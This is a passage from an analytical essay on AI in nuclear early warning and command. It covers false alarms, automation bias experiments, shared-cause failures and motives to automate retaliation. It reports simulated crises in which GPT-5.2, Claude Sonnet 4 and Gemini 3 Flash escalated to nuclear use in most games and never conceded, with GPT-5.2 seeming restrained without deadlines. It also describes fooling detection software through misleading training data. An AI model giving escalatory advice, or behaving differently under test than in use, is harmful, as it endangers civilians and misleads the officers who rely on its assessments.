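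Both attacks are harder to carry out against a warning satellite than against a program that sorts photographs, because the attacker would have to change the heat of a real rocket or break into a military network. But many of the launches available for training missile-detection software are the opponent's own tests. A country that flew its missiles differently in war than in tests could mislead software trained on those tests without hacking anything. This is an inference from how the data arise, not a documented case. A nuclear-armed opponent would usually want the software to miss an attack, since a false alarm could bring missiles down on its own territory, but a third party that wanted two enemies to fight would prefer a false alarm.

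Some failures can occur without an attacker or a badly trained model. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways that nobody predicted. They are also tightly coupled, so one step sets off the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices do not always help, because they add more parts that can interact.

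The false alarm of June 1980 is a good example of how complexity can cause failures, because it arose from a safety check, NORAD's constant testing of its lines. The system was loosely coupled, however, so officers had time to compare their displays with the sensors. Automating the comparison or the response would remove that time.

Horowitz thinks the risk of adding AI to nuclear systems depends partly on why the Cold War passed without an accidental nuclear war. Adding AI is inherently risky if the main reason was luck, but if it was careful planning and training, these may be able to keep AI safe too. A handful of false alarms that ended well is not enough evidence to show which explanation is right.

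### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model would probably enter nuclear command as an analyst or adviser, so the main concern is bad judgement. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. The two powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

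On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. At the nuclear levels, the program sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and notified only the side that made the choice.

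In 95% of the games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, but that figure may be a little high because it includes every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of those are only threats against cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents caused the other two by pushing GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding, even symbolically.

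The game's rules rewarded escalation, which makes these results less alarming. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario the models were told that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Payne reports no games played by people under the same rules, so it is hard to know how much of the 95% comes from the models and how much from the game.

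Two other experiments from 2024, both cited by Payne, make it less likely that the rules explain everything. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

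GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline, and this is the result most relevant to restraint. Without a deadline, it reached the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that threshold in every game and won 75% of them. Someone who had tested it only in the open-ended games would have concluded that it was too cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

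The games give a reason to distrust safety tests that use only one kind of situation. Officers who ask a model for options during a missile alert have a deadline of minutes, and a model that had seemed restrained in trials could give them belligerent advice. The games don't measure how likely a real command system would be to launch. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and all three companies have since released newer models, which may be more or less aggressive.

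### How much people over-trust machines

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on how readily people follow bad advice from a computer. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, report when they passed points on a map and press buttons when gauges went into the red. Half had a computer aid that told them when to act. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and map were always right.

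The aid gave no alert for six events that needed a response. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students without one. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time. Psychologists call the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed instructions commission errors. In a warning centre, an omission error could mean missing an attack, and a commission error could mean acting on a false alarm.

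According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the professional pilots in a related simulator test made the same mistake, shutting down an engine after a false fire warning. They did so although their briefing had reminded them of five other signs of fire that they could check. Afterwards they said that the warning alone would not have justified shutting down the engine.

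The students with the aid did better overall, which people who quote these error rates often leave out. They responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, against 84 for the students without it. The aid made responses slightly better on the 88 events it handled correctly and much worse on the other 12. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about a fifth of the events. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which may be reasonable for a simulator task but is absurd for nuclear warning, where obeying one false alarm could outweigh decades of small improvements.

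The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when the aid was right 94% of the time, both in noticing events and in giving instructions. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that calling such errors "over-reliance" can misstate their causes and so lead to the wrong remedies. They argue that training, the usual response, does not address every cause.

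Skitka tested several remedies on another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member, telling students to verify all of the aid's output, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors. Those students followed an average of 2.6 of the aid's six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The second crew member also had to do multiplication problems, so this was an imperfect test of two people watching a screen. The result is still worrying for nuclear forces, which rely on two-person rules to stop one officer from launching alone, because both officers may believe the same false display.

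Experiments from the 1990s on students earning course credit are limited evidence of how people would behave in a modern command post. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a military task and a far larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

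People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving its advice. The chance peaked at 25% among those with a modest background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The pattern fits their theory, but the differences are small. The figures also include cases where people took good advice, so they don't measure how often people were wrong to change their answers.

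Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Only about half of the trials contained wrong advice. In those trials, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

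Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference between the cadets and the public. But the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, which weakens the explanation based on skill without ruling it out. The experiment also tested only commission errors, so it cannot show whether cadets would notice an attack that the software had missed.

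Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. American officers have learned from many false alarms to doubt their warning screens. Software that removed nearly all of those alarms might also make officers less likely to doubt the few that remained.

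### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. Patriot's software tracks flying objects and helps tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and it contributed to both mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that started with an error in the automated aid. They add that the usual practice was to leave the system on its automated settings.

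Horowitz treats the shootdowns as an example of automation bias, but the longer account suggests this is only part of the explanation. Soldiers who leave a weapon on its usual settings are doing what their organisation expects. If official procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the excess trust to a decision higher up rather than to bias in the individual operator. A nuclear command with excellent, sceptical officers could still make the same mistake if its procedures called for too much trust in automation.

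The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine that performs better than the alternative. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A nuclear command with the same aversion might ignore software that had correctly identified an alarm as false.

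Kahn and colleagues report that this kind of distrust was much more common than automation bias, with both cadets and the public rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably far too high. It is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, and Kahn and colleagues count 1,592 of them. But the experiment should have produced only about 1,560 trials with any AI advice at all, since 702 people each played five easier rounds and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer was right and who had no reason to change it because the AI agreed. Distrust of good machines is a real problem, as the *Vincennes* shows, but this experiment is weak evidence of how common it is.

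### Which errors are final

Nobody can undo a nuclear launch, but most of the automated tasks in nuclear command come well before one, and commanders can call off a mistaken alert. Irreversibility is therefore a much stronger reason to limit automation of the launch decision than of the tasks around it.

Research on automation outside the military supports a similar division. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* cites earlier work showing that full automation is often best for rigid tasks that seldom fail, and contrasts these with decisions in changing environments. Sending a coded order to a submarine is close to a rigid task, but deciding whether radar tracks are an attack and choosing a response are not.

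Automation bias blurs the division between automated analysis and human launch decisions. If software wrongly reports an attack with 99% confidence and a president approves a launch because of it, there was a human in the loop, but the error started with a machine that had no authority to launch anything. Governments therefore have to be careful about how much interpretation they automate before the launch decision, as well as about automating the decision itself, and it is harder to write a rule for interpretation.

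### Whether knowledge produces restraint

Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks governments know about these dangers and have selfish reasons to guard against them. Militaries want weapons that work, and a system with serious safety flaws does not work. They also want weapons they can control, especially nuclear ones. He cites Robin Rand, who in 2016 led the command in charge of American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Rand wanted the new B-21 bomber to have a crew, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz admits that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons is a large exception.

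He does not assume that militaries will always judge AI correctly. In his model, a new technology goes through three periods:

- **Automation bias:** People expect more from the technology than it can deliver, and they stop looking for errors.
- **Trust gap:** The technology has improved, but disappointment or accidents have made people trust it less than they should. Union generals in the American Civil War, for instance, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available.
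- **Calibration:** With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

Horowitz considers the period of automation bias the most dangerous for nuclear stability. The worst case is a system that is impressive enough for a military to deploy but still has serious flaws. A trust gap can also do harm, because officers may ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. But he allows that a little too much distrust could be useful in missile detection, to guard against automation bias.

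Horowitz calls the curve notional. For nuclear warning, the model's least convincing claim is that experience teaches users how far to trust a system, because officers have many false alarms to learn from and no real attacks. They can learn that their software raises too many alarms, but not whether it would miss an attack. Developers also replace language models so often that users may have only just learned one model's faults when the next arrives.

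Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the best-known challenge to the idea that nuclear organisations learn from their mistakes. Sagan studied American accidents and near misses and argued that the organisations involved had strong motives to hide errors, play them down or blame individual operators, so lessons failed to reach the people who needed them. If he is right, a government's files may contain relevant knowledge that its leaders never receive.

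The American false alarms partly support Sagan. NORAD knew about the danger before the 1979 alarm and requested a separate test computer, but the request went unfunded. Strategic Air Command did learn, though slowly. It tightened its rules for alerting the bombers after June 1980, following three false alarms in seven months. The Soviet record is too sparse for a similar judgement.

Even a military that remembers its accidents has to weigh them against AI's recent successes, some of which are impressive. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data to find targets. Before 2026, an Army corps using it with 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

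Commanders who have seen such results will wonder what similar software could do for missile warning. Officers who use targeting software deal with many targets and can sometimes learn afterwards whether the software was right, but missile-warning officers may go a whole career without seeing a real attack. They could easily pick up their colleagues' confidence in AI without ever getting the experience to judge whether it was justified.

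## Automation that helps people catch false alarms

A government that worries about automation bias may still want more automation in its warning system, because machines can also expose errors. Horowitz and colleagues treat this as an exception to their forecast of restraint. Officers ended past false alarms by comparing the warning with something else, such as a second sensor. Software can make such comparisons in seconds, without skipping any as a frightened officer might. Officers would then have more time to think about what the comparisons left unsettled.

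Data fusion can expose a false alarm by predicting what the next sensor should detect. A satellite that picks up a rising missile gives a rough launch point and heading. Software can use these to calculate when and where the missile should come into radar view. If the radar finds nothing there, the alarm becomes doubtful. According to Saltini and colleagues, American software already matches satellite detections with radar tracks, works out where and when each weapon would land, and checks the result against intelligence databases. They expect AI to do this faster and to get better at telling warheads from decoys.

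Anomaly detection software learns what normal readings look like and flags departures from them. Agahi suggests using it on the warning system itself, where an odd pattern may mean that a sensor has failed. Intelligence agencies could also use it on an opponent's forces. Horowitz and colleagues compare the simpler version to antivirus software, which looks for known signs of trouble, and note that machine learning can pick out unusual activity that nobody has described in advance. At best, this would reassure leaders that an opponent's forces were following their usual routine. If the software flagged something unusual, it could not identify whether the cause was an attack, because nobody has data on what precedes one.

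The five alarms that people dismissed between 1960 and 1995 give a rough idea of what such software could have done. The last column of the table is inferred from the causes of each alarm.

| False alarm | What misled the system | What software could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | Whether the moon was in the radar's view |
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulated attack data on live displays | Whether the sensors had reported the same missiles |
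| NORAD, 1980 | A chip that changed zeros to 2s | Whether outgoing messages matched NORAD's own missile count |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight reflected from high clouds, on the usual account | Whether the sun was at an angle that causes glare |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A real rocket, after the notice of its launch went astray | Whether any country had announced a launch |

These simple rules don't need machine learning. In 1979 and 1980 officers made much the same comparisons by hand, so software would have saved some minutes and perhaps kept the bomber crews from starting their engines. But the rules are easy to list only in hindsight, and the next false alarm will probably have a cause that nobody has listed. In that case, the outcome will depend on what the officers see on their screens and how they interpret it.

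### What the machine measures and what the person judges

The Soviet warning display of 1983 was poorly designed for an officer who needed to question its alerts. Horowitz and colleagues describe a siren and a large red screen that flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov recalled that the system gave the alert its highest level of confidence, while he put the odds of a real attack at about even. The satellite had measured a flash, and interpreting it as a missile strike required two inferences: that a rocket caused the flash, and that the rocket was a weapon headed for the Soviet Union. The software had made both inferences before Petrov saw the alert.

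A display that read "flash" would have left those inferences to him. Horowitz and colleagues recommend this kind of wording because it makes automation bias less likely, though they admit that it takes longer because the officer has an extra step. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, give a similar example. Software that recognises a missile taking on fuel could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". An analyst who reads "fueling" may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" already contains a conclusion, which could be wrong if the crew is only running an exercise.

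Software has to do some of the interpretation, because an infrared satellite records a stream of brightness values that no officer could read in time. Even the word "flash" interprets those values, though only modestly. The wording should go no further than the sensor's evidence, and the officer should be able to see the underlying data. Depp and Scharre leave open how much of that data people ought to review, and whether it is enough for them to see only the algorithm's conclusion.

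They argue more firmly that a person cannot watch a machine for hours and then suddenly notice that it has gone wrong and take over. Horowitz and colleagues add that people who rely on automation lose the skills they would need to step in. Officers therefore need regular practice in judging doubtful signals. American duty officers used to get plenty of it from conference calls about routine events. A very good filter would remove most of that practice, and commanders would have to replace it with drills.

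### When two checks are independent

Adding a second sensor or a second piece of software can make false alarms much rarer, but the size of the reduction is easy to miscalculate. Suppose each of two warning channels gives a false report once in 1,000 checks, and the system raises an alarm only when both report an attack at the same time. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong on the same check is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. With one check an hour, that means a false alarm about every 114 years.

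Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects both at once, such as a faulty computer that handles both feeds. The shared cause alone produces a joint error once in 10,000 checks. The remaining errors still coincide by chance, but less than once in a million checks, so they hardly matter:

0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.0001008

The system now gives a false alarm about once in 10,000 checks, or roughly every 14 months, even though the accuracy of each channel hasn't changed.

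Better sensors would barely help, because removing every error except the shared ones would still leave the rate at one in 10,000. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would not change it either. Cutting the shared portion from a tenth of the errors to a hundredth would lower the rate to about one in 91,000. A state with a limited budget should therefore pay for finding shared causes before buying more accurate equipment.

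Shared causes of failure can be hard to see in advance. Horowitz and colleagues report that in 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, parts of their fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. All eight ran the same software, so a commander who counted on at least one of them to navigate would have been relying on a single program.

An AI filter is a second check only to the extent that it differs from the older warning software. If it uses the same satellite feed, it can catch a mistake in that software's rules. But when sunlight on a cloud looks like a rocket plume, both programs start from the same misleading image. A filter that uses radar data is more independent, because radar works on a different physical principle. Even so, if the radar and satellite filters were trained on the same simulated attacks, they share any errors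 in the simulation.

Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data, just as it requires two kinds of sensor to agree. This would protect against programming errors and bad training data, but less well against deliberate deception. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one neural network often fooled another, even when the second had learned from entirely separate examples. Two algorithms that analyze one sensor's data are a weaker safeguard than two sensors.

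Engineers can test part of this by running both channels on recorded data. Warning satellites record harmless heat sources all the time, so a military could use 100,000 of them. With the error rates above, independent channels should make about 0.1 joint errors, so probably none, while channels that share a tenth of their errors should make about ten, a difference that would be easy to see. The test would not reveal a failing chip or a training tape in the wrong machine, because the recorded data don't include these faults, nor would it show whether both channels would miss the same real attack.

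### Whether faster warning gives leaders more time

Automation could also give leaders more time to decide. In an invented example, a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. If detection and confirmation take 6 minutes, the conference calls 5, and sending and carrying out the order 4, the President has 10 minutes to decide. Software that cut 2 minutes from the confirmation would give him 12.

Software can speed up only some of these steps. A ground radar can't detect a missile until it climbs above the radar's horizon. The Defense Innovation Unit wants near-instant results from its threat-tracking software, but the software can't analyze data that don't exist yet. Most of the time that software could save is in the work people do between the sensor's detection and the conference call.

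Planners might also use the 2 minutes gained from faster warning to set the President's deadline earlier, so that more missiles would be clear of their silos when the warheads arrived. He would then have only 10 minutes again. The incoming warheads set the real deadline, so a government is free to reserve the extra time for deliberation, but it would have to write that rule into its procedures and defend it against officers who want a larger margin.

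Horowitz and colleagues point out that speeding up the launch could also allow more time for the decision, because a President who knows that the order will go out quickly can wait longer before giving it. But a faster launch leaves fewer steps at which someone could stop a mistake, so it is safer to save time before the decision than after it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, accepts that AI could improve early warning but thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

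The false alarm of June 1980 complicates the argument that people need more time to catch false alarms. The officers almost immediately doubted what their screens showed, but on Podvig's reading they lacked a procedure for acting on that doubt.

### False confidence, early launches and wasted tools

Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He worries more about false confidence in what leaders read than about a machine that launches missiles, which he considers easy to prohibit. Errors in one model can pass to the next, and many of these models are in intelligence and conventional systems that nobody thinks of as nuclear.

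An image-recognition program might mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher. A second program, which counts launchers that have left their bases, would then include the truck in its total. A language model would write that launcher activity had increased, and an officer would repeat this in a briefing. The President would hear a fluent summary that appeared to have several sources, but all of them would depend on the same misidentified truck. This is the same shared-cause problem as two sensors wired to one computer, but it is much harder to notice.

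Agahi thinks conventional war has already shown the danger of trusting AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Her example is the strike that killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, at an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran. American forces were using AI in that campaign to analyse intelligence and identify targets.

Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Defense Innovation Unit's request includes a related technical requirement that the software record the provenance of its data, or where each piece of information came from. Using this record, an analyst could trace the sentence about launchers back to the truck. It is doubtful that anyone would do so when missiles appeared to be on the way, given how little Skitka's on-screen reminders achieved.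 The record is probably more useful in the days before a crisis peaks, when analysts have time to check it.

Better warning could also make launch on warning more attractive. No one appears to have documented a case, but the argument follows from the threshold rule. In the middle row of the earlier table, an alarm has a 50% chance of being real. A hundredfold cut in false alarms raises that to 99%. A state with a vulnerable arsenal and a launch threshold of 67% would not have launched on any false alarm under the old system, but it would launch on the few that remained under the new one.

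The Soviet decision in the late 1960s not to rely on launch on warning gives this some historical support, since one reason for it was that radar detected attacks late, and better sensors would have weakened that reason. The effect should be small for a state with a secure second strike, whose threshold stays near 99%. Better warning is therefore most dangerous for states without a secure second strike, which also have the most to gain from it.

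Refusing such software also has a downside. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in which people preferred a human forecaster even after watching an algorithm do better, and lost faith in the algorithm faster than in a person when it made a mistake. They also cite a survey by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald, which found that soldiers who direct air strikes tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board to drones. The soldiers thought the pilot had more at stake, but there was no evidence that this made pilots perform better. Other military personnel dispute the finding. If commanders react to warning software in the same way, a single error could lead them to switch off a tool that would have exposed the next false alarm.

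A state could limit the risk by using software only to check alarms, never to raise them. For instance, a program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its missile count would have caught the fault of June 1980, and it could not have issued an attack warning itself. But such a program could also flag a real attack as a possible false alarm, so officers would have to be free to overrule it.

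### VRYAN and Able Archer 83

VRYAN (a Russian abbreviation for "surprise nuclear missile attack") was a KGB program for telling Soviet leaders when to strike first. It was an early attempt to use a computer to warn of an attack before anyone launched a missile. From the late 1970s, Soviet leaders increasingly feared that the United States had abandoned détente and wanted decisive military superiority.

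The intelligence officers who supplied VRYAN's data knew what their superiors believed about American intentions, and according to Horowitz and colleagues, they tended to send information that fitted those beliefs. The program turned their reports into assessments that confirmed the leaders' fears, which gave the officers even more reason to send alarming reports. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to trust a calculation than an analyst's opinion.

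VRYAN had many channels, but they were not independent, because nearly all of them shared a cause. A hundred reports from officers who are trying to please the same leaders provide little more evidence than one. More computing power would not have helped, and a better algorithm would have helped only if it could tell which reports the officers had slanted. A language model that summarises intelligence today has the same weakness if the people who write the reports have the same motives.

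Soviet fears reached their height in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual command post exercise. Moscow allegedly put some forces on higher readiness because it suspected the exercise was cover for a real attack. Researchers still disagree about how serious this was. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews the agencies' work, decided that the fear had been real and that the agencies had been too quick to dismiss it. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that there had been no real war scare around the exercise.

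The account of VRYAN in Horowitz and colleagues relies on the board's 1990 report, so it is an American reconstruction of a secret Soviet program. The slanted inputs are a plausible and familiar kind of failure. It is much less clear how much the program's output mattered. It would be mildly encouraging if Miles is right that Soviet leaders did not believe an attack was coming, even though the program reinforced their worst suspicions.

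Indicators of attack can be ambiguous even when they are reported honestly. Horowitz and colleagues note that a country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to launch because it expects to be struck. If two opponents both run warning software of this kind, each side's software will count the other's precautions as evidence of attack.

### What American commanders want from AI

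American commanders present AI as a way to improve decisions that people will still make. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI would give "decision advantage" and called for a human decision in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. His 2025 statement to Congress was the command's first to devote a section to AI in nuclear command. According to Saltini and colleagues, it described AI as "central" to modernising the system, for processing data, sharing information with allies and supporting decisions. Cotton also told senators that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

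Six months later Shanahan, who quotes that testimony, wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear-armed state intending to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's word "central". Most likely, the two men define the system differently, and Shanahan means the formal chain while Cotton also includes the data that flow into it, which are what matter for false alarms.

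Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, came closest to the time-saving argument in a speech to an intelligence conference in August 2026. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst, which gives intelligence agencies more room to warn leaders. He ruled out replacing people in key decisions and admitted that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology. He also said the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly, including for command and control, would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage".

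Correll described the same technology differently in an opponent's hands. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) quotes his warning that adversaries could use AI for disinformation, cyber operations and targeting that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". Both descriptions may be correct. But a Russian or Chinese planner can read the same speech and see their own AI as the advantage and American AI as the danger. If the advantage is possibly existential, as Correll says, they have a strong motive to hurry.

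Official policy also favours speed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs the military and intelligence agencies to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models "without delay". It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and gives the agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons and leaves sensitive matters to a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether stricter tests apply to software that helps judge a missile warning.

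## Fear for the second strike as a reason to automate

Horowitz and colleagues forecast restraint, except among governments that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. They expect such a government to be more willing to automate early warning, keep uncrewed nuclear weapons on patrol, let weapons choose some of their own targets, or automate part of the launch procedure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz restates the hypothesis for modern AI, proposing that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that let a war escalate at machine speed.

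Fear of a surprise nuclear attack would make a government accept a higher risk of accidental launch. Suppose a government puts the chance of such an attack at 1 in 1,000 a year and thinks an automated launch system would halve it by making retaliation more certain. The system then removes a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year. If an accidental launch would be as bad as a surprise attack, the government is better off as long as the system launches by accident less than once in 2,000 years. A government that puts the chance of attack at 1 in 100,000 a year would need a system with less than one accidental launch in 200,000 years.

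The frightened government can therefore accept an accident rate 100 times higher. Neither government could test whether a system meets such a standard, and the frightened one has the stronger motive to guess that the accident rate is low. The calculation also depends on what each government believes about its enemies, so a government that wrongly thinks its arsenal is vulnerable has the same motive to automate as one that is right to think so.

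This argument holds only if automation would make retaliation more certain, and would do so better than the alternatives. That depends on what the government expects to lose in the attack.

### Losing the weapons and losing the command

To retaliate, a state needs weapons that survive the attack and a valid order that reaches them. Let S be the chance that enough weapons survive, and C the chance that an order gets through if they do. The chance of retaliation is then S × C.

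Suppose a state's submarines give it a 95% chance of still having weapons to retaliate with after a first strike, but an attack on the capital would leave only a 50% chance of getting an order out. The chance of retaliation is then 47.5%. Building more submarines might raise the chance that weapons survive to 99%, but this would lift the chance of retaliation only to 49.5%. An automated back-up that sent the order in 90% of the cases where the leaders could not would raise the chance of getting an order out to 95% and the chance of retaliation to about 90%.

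Now suppose the leaders are safe but their missiles are not, so that S is 10% and C is 95%. The chance of retaliation is 9.5%, and even a perfect command system would raise it only to 10%. Automating command therefore helps mainly against decapitation and does little for a state whose weapons would not survive.

Automation can protect the weapons themselves only by acting quickly. Software that detected an attack and launched the missiles before the enemy's warheads arrived would prevent the loss of both the missiles and the ability to order their launch. But this is launch on warning with fewer human checks, so a false alarm could start a war. A system that waits to detect nuclear explosions before launching avoids most of that danger but cannot save missiles that the explosions destroy. Horowitz and colleagues mention threats to both weapons and command but treat them as one kind of insecurity,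 although a government choosing a remedy has to distinguish between them.

### What a government can do instead of automating

States usually protect their weapons by hiding them in submarines, moving them around on trucks or building more of them, none of which requires a machine to make decisions.

Command is harder to protect, partly because governments make it fragile on purpose. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, explains that nuclear command posts are scarce, have few connections and mostly send orders in one direction. This helps prevent a launch by a rogue officer or politician, but the loss of a few posts could disable the whole system. A network with many small nodes and many routes between them, like the internet, keeps working after losing many nodes, but it costs more, is less efficient and is harder to control.

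Even so, a few extra links can greatly increase the chance that at least one survives an attack. If each link has a 50% chance of surviving, and the links fail independently, that chance is 75% with two links, about 88% with three and about 94% with four. In the example above, three additional links would be nearly as good as the automated back-up, and a person would still give the order. If one cyberattack could disable all the links, adding more would help much less. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* therefore also recommends using several kinds of aircraft, submarine and missile, so that an enemy needs a separate way into each.

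Some automation strengthens these links without automating the decision to launch. Horowitz and colleagues suggest uncrewed aircraft that relay messages when satellites fail, and networks that reroute themselves around jamming or damage. A frightened government or a cautious one could want these tools, so their spread would not be evidence for the hypothesis, which concerns automation that increases the risk of nuclear war.

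Pre-delegation also protects against decapitation. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave subordinates authority to launch in various circumstances. An officer with this authority can notice that something is wrong, as Petrov did, but might also launch without good reason. The leader has to trust the officer, which some leaders would find harder than trusting a machine.

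Fear for the second strike gives a government a reason to act, but automation is only one possible remedy. It becomes attractive when the others cost too much, take too long to build or require more trust than the leader has. A poor state with a few dozen missiles and a capital near the border has fewer choices than a rich state that can buy submarines and relay aircraft.

### Finding every missile and submarine

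The hypothesis also depends on there being a threat to the second strike. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Mobile missiles travel on large trucks, which crews hide in forests, tunnels and sheds. Satellites, drones and other sensors can monitor the roads, and machine learning can sort the images far faster than analysts. An attacker might then know where most of the trucks were.

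Horowitz and colleagues doubt that the surveillance Lieber and Press describe is enough for a disarming strike. Lieber and Press assume a satellite pass every 24 minutes, supported by drones and other aircraft. A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 12 kilometres between passes, and another 15 during the half-hour flight of a missile from another continent. Drones could fill some of the gaps, but in a war the defender would shoot at them, jam them and put out decoys. Lieber and Press's scenario therefore fits a surprise attack in peacetime better than an attack during a war.

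The attacker must also destroy nearly everything. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is less than 8%. It rises to about 61% if the chance for each launcher is 99%, and reaches 95% only at 99.9%. One surviving missile could destroy a city, so even a confident attacker would have reason to hesitate. The attacker's odds would be much better if the launchers shared a weakness, such as a radio network that gave away all their positions.

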